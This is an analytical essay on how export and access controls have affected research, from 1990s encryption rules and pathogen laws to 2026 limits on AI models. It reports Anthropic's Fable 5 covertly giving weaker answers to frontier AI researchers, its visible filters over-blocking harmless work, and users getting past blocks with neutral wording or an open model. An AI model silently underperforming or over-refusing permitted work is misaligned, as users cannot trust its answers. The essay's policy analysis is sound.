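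Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way round this in 1994. The receiving chip used a checksum of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values, to test whether the block was genuine. A caller could send random blocks to a chip until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with the device Blaze tested. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and the block would be useless to the police.

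Clipper failed mainly because hardly anyone wanted it. Its use was voluntary, and foreign customers had no reason to choose a phone whose keys the US government held. The government was almost the only substantial buyer. The administration had hoped that its purchases would make the chip a standard, but private buyers chose encryption without government-held keys.

### Weak modes that outlived the rules

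A browser and a website have to agree on how to encrypt their traffic. In the 1990s, programmers gave both of them weak "export" modes so that an American server could connect with a foreign customer's browser. Nobody needed these modes after 2000, but they stayed in server software without visible trouble. In 2015 and 2016, researchers showed that attackers could use them against people whose modern browsers requested strong encryption.

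Beurdouche and colleagues described one such attack, later named FREAK, in *A Messy State of the Union* (2015). It works against RSA, a method whose security depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors:

1. A browser asks a website for strong encryption. An attacker on the same network intercepts the request and changes it to ask for export mode.
2. The website replies with a 512-bit RSA key, the longest that the old export rules allowed. RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table above, because factoring a number is easier than guessing it.
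3. A bug in the browser makes it accept the weak key, although it never asked for one.
4. The attacker factors the 512-bit number, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing in 2015. Many websites used the same weak key until someone restarted the server, so the attacker could do this in advance.
5. The attacker can now unlock the secret that protects the connection, and can read or change everything sent over it.

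Two more attacks followed within a year. Adrian and colleagues presented Logjam in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It did much the same to Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. Aviram and colleagues presented *DROWN* (2016), which used the 40-bit modes of an obsolete protocol to break modern connections to any server that shared a key with it. The researchers scanned the internet to see how many sites were exposed:

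| Attack | Remnant of the export rules | Share of encrypted websites exposed |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 512-bit RSA keys | 37% |
| Logjam, May 2015 | 512-bit Diffie–Hellman | 3% |
| DROWN, March 2016 | 40-bit keys in an obsolete protocol | 22% |

These shares are for sites with certificates that browsers trust. Among the million most popular sites, the shares for Logjam and DROWN were higher, at about 8% and 25%. The NSA's public website was vulnerable to FREAK.

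No public evidence shows that criminals used these attacks on a large scale, so the known harm is mostly the work of fixing the servers. Careless maintenance was partly to blame, since programmers could have removed the export modes at any time after January 2000. But the government had created the modes and had no plan for removing them.

### The case for delay

Defenders of the controls can accept most of this history and still think the policy succeeded. The NSA never needed to keep strong encryption from everyone, and a determined foreign ministry could get it. But intelligence agencies also learn a great deal from people who use whatever encryption their software provides, and for most of the 1990s the controls kept strong encryption out of the standard international versions of American software. If the aim was to delay strong mass-market encryption, the controls seem to have delayed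 it for about eight years after the 40-bit agreement.

The National Research Council took this argument seriously. It wanted national policy to promote the widespread use of cryptography, and it recommended relaxing export controls gradually, without abolishing them, to give intelligence agencies time to adapt. *Confronting a Crisis*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, which opposed the controls, presented the council's study as a surprising rejection of the government's policy. But the study also recommended relaxing the controls more slowly than many in the industry wanted.

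The controls probably caused only part of the delay. Most web traffic stayed unencrypted until about 2016, long after companies could export encryption freely. Certificates cost money, encryption slowed servers, and many site owners saw no need for it. Some of those obstacles would have slowed adoption in the 1990s even without the controls. What the NSA learned in the extra years is secret, so nobody outside government can compare the benefit with the harm.

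### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

Controls on encryption products mostly affected sales, and a company's own engineers could still work with the strongest methods they knew. The NSA's dispute with academic cryptographers between 1977 and 1981 is a closer precedent for the effect on research.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing in a personal capacity, sent a letter warning an engineering society that presenting cryptography papers at its conferences might break the arms export rules. Martin Hellman of Stanford had helped invent public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Two of his students were due to present papers that October. Stanford's lawyer was confident he could defend Hellman but less sure about the students, so Hellman gave their talks while they stood beside him. At MIT, the inventors of RSA stopped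 mailing copies of their paper for several months.

The government also had a stronger tool, a 1951 law that lets it forbid patent applicants to disclose their inventions. In 1978 it issued such secrecy orders to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and to a group of inventors in Seattle with a voice scrambler. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew them within the year. Justice Department lawyers had meanwhile concluded that using the arms export rules to stop academics from publishing their ideas would be unconstitutional.

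Academics and the NSA settled on voluntary review. In 1981 a committee with members from both groups proposed that authors send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, who was on the committee, dissented. Nobody seems to have measured how much research this system delayed or discouraged. The field grew quickly afterward, but because researchers were free to ignore the system, we can't infer much from that growth about how a strict one would affect research.

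Two later cases show how hard it was to keep cryptographic research secret. In 1987 the government put a secrecy order on a method for proving one's identity, but soon withdrew it. Three Israeli researchers had invented the method in Israel and already presented it in public. In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the NSA's request, not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose talks Hellman had given for them. Someone passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

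Even a well-kept secret lasts only until someone else has the same idea, and how long that takes varies greatly. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found the essentials of RSA in 1973, and the MIT group found it independently four years later, in 1977. IBM's cryptographers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, in 1974 and kept quiet about it after talking to the NSA. Academics didn't publish it until about 1990, roughly sixteen years later.

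### The reported pause of 2026

The newest dispute is about attacks on encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been warning the government since the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

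The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research* (2026). Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) describes a wider pause, citing Reuters' sources who said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google had stopped its work in November.

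On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). But the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics meant to withstand quantum computers.

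Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to prevent them from helping to develop new attacks. These safeguards control access by task, and they apply to the companies' own staff.

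The statement did not announce a pause, and accounts differ on whether all three companies paused. Reuters' two sources said all three had stopped, while VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. On December 8 the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). On November 30 Anthropic had published new results on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods. If it had been under a pause since October, the pause either exempted finished work or covered much less than all cryptography.

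Stricter rules may follow, since the NSA has shown the companies proposals that would require government security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would be binding or who would enforce them. VandeHei also reports that the agency sometimes slows unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If he is right, the government already controls access to some frontier models without announcing it.

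One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and pointed out that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison is misleading because the two months were lost in one field, while the 90 days are a gap in general capability. The pause changed the direction of research far more than its overall speed. As a made-up example, if cryptography took up 1% of a company's research effort, stopping it for 60 days would lose about 0.6 days' worth of the company's total research, and less if the people and chips moved to other projects. New attacks on ciphers also probably don't do much to improve AI models.

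Restricting the strongest models could be a serious loss for cryptography, because they may be the best tools the field has ever had. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, but opposes slowing the discoveries. She won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She argues that ciphers earn trust by surviving attempts to break them, and that nobody can assume a discovery will stay within one country or a few AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a different view in a podcast, saying the government was right to decide how such work proceeds.

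The joint statement gives Goldwasser some support, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months, whereas GCHQ's head start on RSA lasted four years. If Chinese models are about 90 days behind, an American pause might delay a rival's discovery only slightly, or not at all. It could still prevent the theft of finished work, which might give defenders some useful time, though much less than they need. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and a presidential order from June 2026 had given federal agencies until 2035.

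The clearance proposal would also recreate the problem of the 1987 secrecy order. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. AI companies employ many foreign experts, so the companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve the research for Americans.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort was doomed because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Many people draw this lesson from the 1990s. It applies fairly well to training methods and attacks on ciphers, but badly to frontier models.

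The plainest difference between encryption software and model weights is how easily they can be copied. Volunteers in Europe scanned about 6,000 printed pages to recreate one version of PGP. At 3,000 characters a page, a single terabyte of model weights would fill more than 300 million pages, over 50,000 times as many. An encryption program also ran on any home computer, while a frontier model needs a large number of expensive chips, so a government that can't stop the weights from crossing a border may still be able to limit how many people can use them.

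Hosted models are also easier to supervise. An AI company can log each request and refuse the next one, whereas PGP's developer couldn't see what a customer abroad did with a copy or take it back. A sponsored post published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, makes this point about the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Open-weight models don't allow this supervision, because anyone can keep and run a copy, as they could with PGP.

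Restricting physical goods such as chips doesn't guarantee a lasting lead. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026) that three years of US restrictions on advanced chips failed to open a durable gap with China, and may have pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models of their own. Their evidence shows that rivals can catch up under export controls, but not that the controls made no difference, since the gap might have narrowed faster without them. They also note that Beijing discouraged its companies from buying a better American chip when Washington allowed it, so American controls don't fully explain which chips Chinese companies use.

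Algorithmic secrets are much more like encryption than model weights are, because people can carry them in their heads, as they could a cipher design. Companies that test similar ideas with similar models are also likely to discover the same methods independently. A rule that protects weights for years might therefore protect the methods behind them for only a few months.

The history of encryption controls offers the least evidence on how much, if at all, access controls would slow AI research. Export rules limited what Netscape could sell, but they didn't take away the tools its programmers used to write the next browser. An access control on a frontier model does take away a tool that AI researchers use. The voluntary reviews of the 1980s were closer to a restriction on research, but they delayed publication rather than the research itself. Neither case can show whether losing access to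 a model would slow a company's progress by 2% or 20%.

The history is a better guide to how companies respond to a rule that divides people into two groups. Software companies weakened the encryption they sold to Americans because one product was cheaper than two. Anthropic responded similarly to the June order by cutting off American customers too. A company with mixed teams might find it simpler to put everyone on the fallback model than to maintain two sets of tools and keep their results apart. According to the slowdown formula, that would do nearly three times as much damage as restricting only 40% of staff.

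Companies also tend to leave the mechanism for a control in place after it is no longer needed. An AI company that has to restrict some of its staff might build a switch that sends their requests to an older model. If the switch stays in the software after the rule ends, researchers may get worse answers without knowing why. An attacker who learned to trigger it could also choose the older model, perhaps because its safeguards are easier to defeat, much as FREAK let an attacker choose the weaker key. The company could avoid this by recording every such switch and removing it when the rule expires.

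## Measured effects of restricted access in other sciences

There is no measure of how much research the NSA's dispute with academic cryptographers delayed. In other sciences, researchers have measured the effects of access by comparing scientists who lost or gained access to a material, a source of funding or a new invention with similar scientists whose access stayed the same. Their studies cover dangerous pathogens, embryonic stem cells, wartime patents and genetically engineered mice.

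### Anthrax and Ebola after 2001

After letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States in autumn 2001, Congress made controls on pathogens much stricter. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed that October, made it a crime for certain people to possess any pathogen on a government list. The ban covered, among others, people facing serious criminal charges and nationals of countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, unless those nationals were permanent US residents. A second law, in June 2002, required laboratories to register their listed pathogens and submit the name and fingerprints of everyone who needed to handle them, so that the government could check each person.

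Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, examined research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the change. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and isn't on the list. They counted how many papers appeared for every million dollars of US research funding. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010), from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the counts, from which the cost increases follow:

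| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper | Increase relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7x | 3.7x |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3x | 1.5x |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5x | – |

Dias and colleagues summarised the result as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of this research, which is close to the raw increases. But papers on *Klebsiella*, which faced no new rules, also became about 50% more expensive. Adjusting for this leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

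Even these lower figures probably exaggerate the effect of the rules. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't match the funding to particular papers. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, adds that they didn't consider what kind of research the money paid for, or the rising cost of laboratory animals and animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Funding for the field also jumped after the attacks, and a small field may struggle to spend a windfall well. New grants also take years to produce papers. Morse co-chaired the committee that designed an earlier version of the rules, so he has some stake in defending them, but his objections are reasonable.

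The biosecurity rules took up researchers' time and money. Grant writes in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that scientists had to report exact volumes even when moving a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, told him that in 1998 she waited about a month for clearance to enter its most secure laboratory. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months to get into even the less secure training laboratory, though the Army's own stricter rules caused some of that delay. Morse cites a survey from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40% of researchers said they had spent research funds on security upgrades.

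One anthrax expert told Grant that it was "getting grossly impossible to do meaningful research". Yet the number of papers per year rose markedly after 2002, and more institutions joined the field. The rules made each paper cost more, but the government was paying for many more of them. Neither total output nor researchers' accounts alone would have shown both the higher cost per paper and the field's growth.

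New scientists entered the field, but authors also left it at a higher rate than before, an increase that didn't occur in *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that many of those who left may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. Several prominent scientists had said they would give up this work rather than comply with the rules. People who entered later may have minded the rules less because they had never worked without them. If so, scientists would complain less over time even if the burden stayed the same.

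The effect on foreign collaboration is harder to explain. US scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola but fewer on anthrax, and the anthrax decline was in work that didn't require live, virulent bacteria. Rules about possessing pathogens should have affected that work least. Researchers may have avoided foreign partners even where the law allowed them, or the decline may have had another cause.

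### The stem cell shortfall

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still legally work on newer lines, but they had to raise private money and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told the magazine that he was limiting his "effort in this field" because it took time and resources from other work.

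Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect on the whole field. They tracked which later papers cited the main stem cell papers published before the policy, and which countries those later papers came from. For comparison, they did the same with papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes, discovered at about the same time. The policy didn't affect that research, but broader changes, such as the growth of science abroad or the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, would have affected both fields.

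Furman and colleagues estimated that American stem cell research fell 35–40% below the level expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came in 2001–2003, and American researchers largely caught up between 2004 and 2007. Those at elite universities recovered almost completely. The decline was also smaller for papers with foreign co-authors than for purely American ones. After interviewing stem cell researchers, Furman and colleagues concluded that the elite universities had found other funding, and that working with scientists in less restrictive countries was another way to stay in the field.

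The 35–40% figure may overstate how much research was lost, because Furman and colleagues judged American work partly against foreign work, which the policy could also have changed. Suppose American and foreign scientists would each have written 100 papers, but 15 of the American ones were written abroad instead. The United States would then produce 85 papers and other countries 115. American output would be 26% below foreign output, although it had fallen by only 15% and the world's output hadn't changed. Some of the recovery may also reflect new public money rather than scientists' ability to work around the federal limits, because California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004.

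### Inventions kept secret in wartime

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in every 25. The applications covered subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. An inventor who received an order couldn't disclose the invention or obtain a patent, had no right of appeal and could go to prison for disobeying. The government lifted nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945.

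In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used that shared end date to measure how secrecy affected later inventions. An application from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. He took citations by later patents as a sign that other people had developed related ideas. The government had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so he couldn't simply compare secret patents with open ones. Instead, he measured the citation gap between secret and open patents in the same technology class and filing year, then compared the 1940 gap with the 1945 gap.

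After this adjustment, among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents from 1940 were about 13 percentage points less likely than those from 1945 ever to be cited. Patents that the government had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy itself caused the difference. Most of the lost citations would have come from patents filed three or four years later, and after that the gap faded. Secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work by a few years without causing people to forget the inventions permanently.

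Gross found no such effect among firms with government research contracts, or across all patents. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with others who needed it, especially military suppliers. Secrecy may have harmed their work less for that reason, or because they had a customer for inventions they couldn't sell to the public.

The effect of secrecy on what firms worked on lasted much longer. Gross compared how often firms patented in each field before and after the war, according to the share of their wartime applications in that field that had been made secret. For every ten-percentage-point increase in that share, a firm's chance of patenting in the field in 1946–1950 fell by 2.7 percentage points. In 1956–1960, more than a decade after the orders ended, the effect was still 2.5 points. The effect was much larger for firms with fewer than 20 patents before the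 war, at 6.7 points in the first period and 4.0 in the last. Neither larger firms nor government contractors showed a statistically significant change.

Some firms may have kept inventing in these fields without applying for patents. Gross thinks this is less likely, because large firms would then probably have responded more than small ones. A more serious problem with applying his results to AI is that an order also stopped the inventor from making money. Gross searched the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical company DuPont and found almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, compared with about 10% of those from other patents. A firm that couldn't sell its inventions had a good reason to change fields even if its engineers knew everything they needed.

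The total loss to research is unknown. The technologies with the highest share of secret patents grew quickly both before and after the war, and Gross had no suitable comparison group for whole fields. He did find that the orders achieved their purpose, since new technical words from secret patents remained rare in books and other patents during the war and became much more common from 1945.

### Easier access to engineered mice

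A restriction can also reduce the variety of research, but this effect is hard to see in a field that has always had the restriction. The best evidence comes from a case in which scientists gained access. In the 1990s, DuPont controlled the rights to two important kinds of engineered mice. One was unusually prone to cancer, and the other let scientists switch off a chosen gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont's terms made it hard for academic laboratories to share the mice and gave the company claims on the laboratories' discoveries. In the late 1990s, the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, negotiated agreements that relaxed these terms for academics.

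*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked individual mice to the papers that had introduced them, then compared research that built on the affected mice with research that built on other engineered mice, before and after the agreements. Follow-on research increased significantly, mostly because scientists explored more varied lines of work. Easier access also attracted researchers who were new to these mice. Scientists kept making new engineered mice, though they might have stopped if strong property rights had been their main reason for making them.

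Like an AI model, the mice were tools for studying other questions, and scientists who had not made them thought of uses that the makers might never have tried. By the same reasoning, an access control on a frontier model could leave more ideas unexplored than a company would notice from its own output. But losing a tool differs from gaining one, because someone who loses access to a model keeps the results and skills she gained from it, while the newcomers to mouse research were starting from nothing. The agreements also covered mice that were already important, and interest in those mice might have grown faster than interest in others even without the agreements.

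### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

Siloing at AI companies divides people who are working on the same project, which none of these restrictions did. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, divided its staff in this way on a very large scale. There was no similar project without these divisions to compare it with, so the evidence consists of participants' recollections and arguments.

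General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" in his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*. He wanted each person to know everything necessary for his own job and nothing else. This would limit what any one spy could reveal, and Groves believed it also made the work faster, because scientists who couldn't follow other people's problems would concentrate on their own.

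The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, was a partial exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists be able to discuss the whole problem, and Groves reluctantly accepted a regular colloquium for the scientific staff. To compensate, the laboratory strictly limited contact with the outside, including by censoring letters. During the laboratory's opening discussions in April 1943, the physicist Seth Neddermeyer proposed using explosives to compress a ball of plutonium. Most of his colleagues doubted that this would work and preferred a simpler design. In 1944 they found that the simpler design wouldn't work with plutonium, and Neddermeyer's approach became the laboratory's main task.

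The physicist Richard Feynman later described a group of army technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had finished three problems in nine months when Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them. They became enthusiastic, worked at night, invented better methods and finished nine problems in three months, nine times their earlier rate. But Feynman had also just taken charge of the group, and it had learned to run several problems through the machines at once, so it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from knowing the purpose.

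Feynman also recalled that, because information was compartmentalized, staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, didn't know enough about chain reactions to store uranium safely. Los Alamos had to send people to explain the danger.

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, made the strongest claim about delay. He argued that compartments had set the bomb back by more than a year because people in different parts of the project each held a piece of the answer and couldn't combine the pieces. In 1939 Szilard had urged physicists to withhold their results to keep them from Germany, so he didn't oppose secrecy in general. But he and Groves detested each other, and Groves had him followed, so neither is an impartial witness on whether the compartments helped. Szilard's estimate also assumes that someone would have recognised the combined answer and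 that the government would have acted on it promptly.

Openness at Los Alamos also had a drawback. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Stricter limits on sharing information might have reduced what he knew about the laboratory's other work, but he worked on the method for compressing the plutonium and would have needed to know about it under almost any rules.

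### From whole fields to model generations

The percentages from these studies are not reliable estimates for an AI company. The 35–40% shortfall in stem cell research is larger than the 26% slowdown that the formula gives in its high case when everyone at a company loses the newest model. Stem cell researchers who lost federal support for a new cell line had no other line that was nearly as good, whereas an AI researcher can usually use a model a few months older. The restrictions also worked differently, and the researchers measured different things, which makes the numbers even harder to compare.

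The stem cell shortfall mostly disappeared within about six years, and work that built on secret patents caught up within a few years. But firms were still avoiding the affected technologies some fifteen years after the war. A company that has hired different engineers and built different laboratories has little reason to change back when a rule ends. AI researchers can change topics more easily than a chemical company can, since they mostly need chips and code, so a control might redirect their work sooner but for less time. A ban as short as the 19-day one in June 2026 probably wouldn't cause much of a shortfall or redirect much work, because researchers take longer than that to abandon a field.

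A control is also more likely to change the direction of research if researchers can escape it by changing topics. A biologist could avoid the pathogen rules by studying *Klebsiella*. Someone who loses access to a frontier model because of her nationality loses it for every topic. She might still prefer work that depends less on AI, but she has less reason to switch. Controls on specific tasks are more like the pathogen rules. If a company lets its models help with everything except new attacks on encryption, cryptographers who want to use the best tools have a strong reason to study something else.

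In most of these cases, the organizations with the most resources coped best. Elite universities found private money for stem cell research, and large firms stayed in fields that small ones left. The pathogen rules are a partial exception. Research spread to more institutions under them, but generous government funding helped pay for compliance. A large AI company could build secure rooms and hire people to manage clearances, but a university group using the same models probably couldn't. The average effect on a field may therefore not show the loss of its smaller participants.

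Slow clearance would do much more harm in AI than in pathogen research. An Ebola virus is much the same after nine months, but with a new leading model every seven weeks, a new employee who waited six to nine months for clearance would miss about four or five models. If a fifth of a company's research staff are new each year, and each uses a fallback with half the benefit for seven and a half months, an eighth of the staff would be waiting for clearance at any time. In the high case, this would slow the company's overall progress by about 3%.

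The first year could be much worse. If existing staff also had to wait for clearance before using the newest model, the whole company would work 26% more slowly until the approvals arrived, losing nearly two months of progress over seven and a half months. It could avoid most of this loss by letting current staff keep access while investigators checked them, or by reserving the slowest checks for the riskiest roles, as Just Security recommends. The pathogen rules eventually changed in a similar way. They had applied the same controls to every listed pathogen, and scientists complained that this obstructed work on the less dangerous ones. After a presidential order in 2010, the government selected 13 pathogens and toxins for the strictest security.

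## Where restricted work goes

When the United States limited funding for stem cell research, some of the work moved to private funders and foreign partners. AI research can move too. Someone who loses access to one model can send the same request to another, often within minutes. A researcher can also take a job at a company or in a country where she would keep her access. Even if nobody moves, rivals can gain because a control slows only the company it covers. Many people have described switching models, but nobody seems to have counted the researchers who switch employers to keep access, and estimates of what rivals gain come mostly from calculation.

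### Fable 5's limits on AI research

Most access controls are meant to prevent theft, hacking or weapons misuse, and slow AI research only as a side effect. Anthropic tried one that targeted AI research itself. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the model less useful to people building frontier language models, and it didn't plan to tell them when this happened. It disclosed the policy in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. The software developer Simon Willison quoted that paragraph in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

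The limits covered subjects such as pretraining, the software that spreads training across many chips, and the design of the chips themselves. If a user asked about hacking or biology, Fable 5 openly passed the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. If she asked for help with frontier AI development, Fable 5 would answer, but less well than it could. Anthropic named three methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text of a request before the model processes it, for instance by adding an instruction.
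- Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights to change how the model behaves, while leaving the rest alone.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The limits could still affect a large share of one organisation's work. If the affected organisations sent as many requests as the average customer, at least 30% of their requests would have received weaker answers. The share was probably smaller, because these organisations were probably heavier users than average.

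Anthropic gave two reasons. It worried about speeding up AI development, and especially about helping other companies build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but an unenforced rule favours the companies most willing to break it. Anthropic also considered lower use by rivals a safety benefit in itself, because a model that undermined research would do the most harm if another frontier developer used it. Anthropic therefore wanted some of this work to go elsewhere.

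The protest began within hours. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still let its own staff use its best model for frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while everyone else fell behind.

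Howard's objection is a good one if the policy was meant to slow AI development as a whole, since Anthropic is one of the companies setting the pace. The policy makes more sense as a way to keep less careful companies from catching up, but that assumes Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep rivals from using its model this way, even if some of those reasons were competitive, and that its mistake was the secrecy.

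The secrecy probably drove away people whom the limits never affected, because users who can't tell which answers have been weakened have reason to distrust all of them. One researcher, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *Model access for third-parties*, described giving up on Fable 5 for work on unusual model designs, partly for fear of silent sabotage.

Anthropic apologised within two days and made the limits visible. In its apps, Fable 5 now passes flagged requests to the latest Opus model and tells the user. Developers who connect their own software to the model receive a refusal with a reason and can retry with another model. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said it had hidden the limits so that they could be narrow and flag few innocent requests. Visible safeguards have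 to be broader, it said, because users can probe them for gaps.

The visible version therefore blocks more harmless work, so the 0.03% estimate, which described the hidden version, is probably too low for the visible one. Futurism quoted a complaint that the filters were catching research on running models efficiently. In the LessWrong discussion, one person couldn't get help with anything involving pretraining, even for toy models. Another had used about two million tokens (pieces of words) working on several small language models without being blocked. The difference may be due to wording, since the second person had kept the language as neutral as possible.

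Falling back to Opus 4.8 also greatly reduces performance on some of this work. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, achieved an average 70-fold speed-up, compared with 33-fold for Opus 4.8. The older Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.8, at 51-fold, because Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further improvements. Developers who can choose their own fallback might therefore do better with Opus 4.7. These speed-ups come from a small, well-defined task, so they don't mean that research as a whole would take twice as long with Opus 4.8.

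### Insiders and outsiders

Anthropic's limits applied to customers but not to its own researchers. *Model access for third-parties* argues that such differences in access will become a serious problem for safety researchers outside the leading companies. Companies may release their best models late or never, add safeguards that don't apply to staff, charge more than outsiders can afford, or keep the ability to fine-tune a model for themselves. The post's guess is that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones.

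The most recent case fits the low end of that range. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 105 days before the public first got a comparable model, Fable 5. Earlier lags were shorter and mattered less, because successive models were closer together.

A constant lag becomes more costly if AI progress accelerates. The post illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures Project's model for how much AI speeds up software research:

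| Date in the model | Company staff | Outsiders, 3 months behind | Outsiders, 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8x | about 2x | about 1.5x |
| February 2029 | 84x | 9x | 3.3x |
| May 2029 | 1,700x | 84x | 9x |

In June 2028, staff would have 1.4 times the speed-up of outsiders who were three months behind, and eleven months later about 20 times. The later rows depend on an extreme acceleration that may not happen. According to the post, the table probably overstates the gap, because outsiders mostly do work that AI speeds up less than it does software. The table's dates are also outdated, because the AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier. For now, a loss of a tenth to a third of a researcher's output per generation is a better guide.

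Even a moderate gap could change the direction of research. One commenter expects most good safety work to happen outside the leading company when that work matters most, partly because safety staff at every other AI company will also be outsiders. If that's right, a control that excludes outsiders slows safety research more than capabilities research.

Outsiders who test models don't necessarily get to use them for their own research. Another commenter reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not use Fable 5 with its limits on AI research removed. METR got a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, but only for an evaluation before release. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that give vetted security researchers more freedom, but nobody in the discussion could name an equivalent for AI research. The commenter who expected most safety work to happen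 outside the companies thought that giving outside researchers this freedom would add little risk if, for example, there were only a fifth as many of them as employees with the same access.

### From closed models to open ones

The best-documented switch to an open-weight model came after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial providers' frontier models. This meant submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, so the attacker's data never left its systems. The team finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and benefits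 from stories like this, but its account is first-hand and specific.

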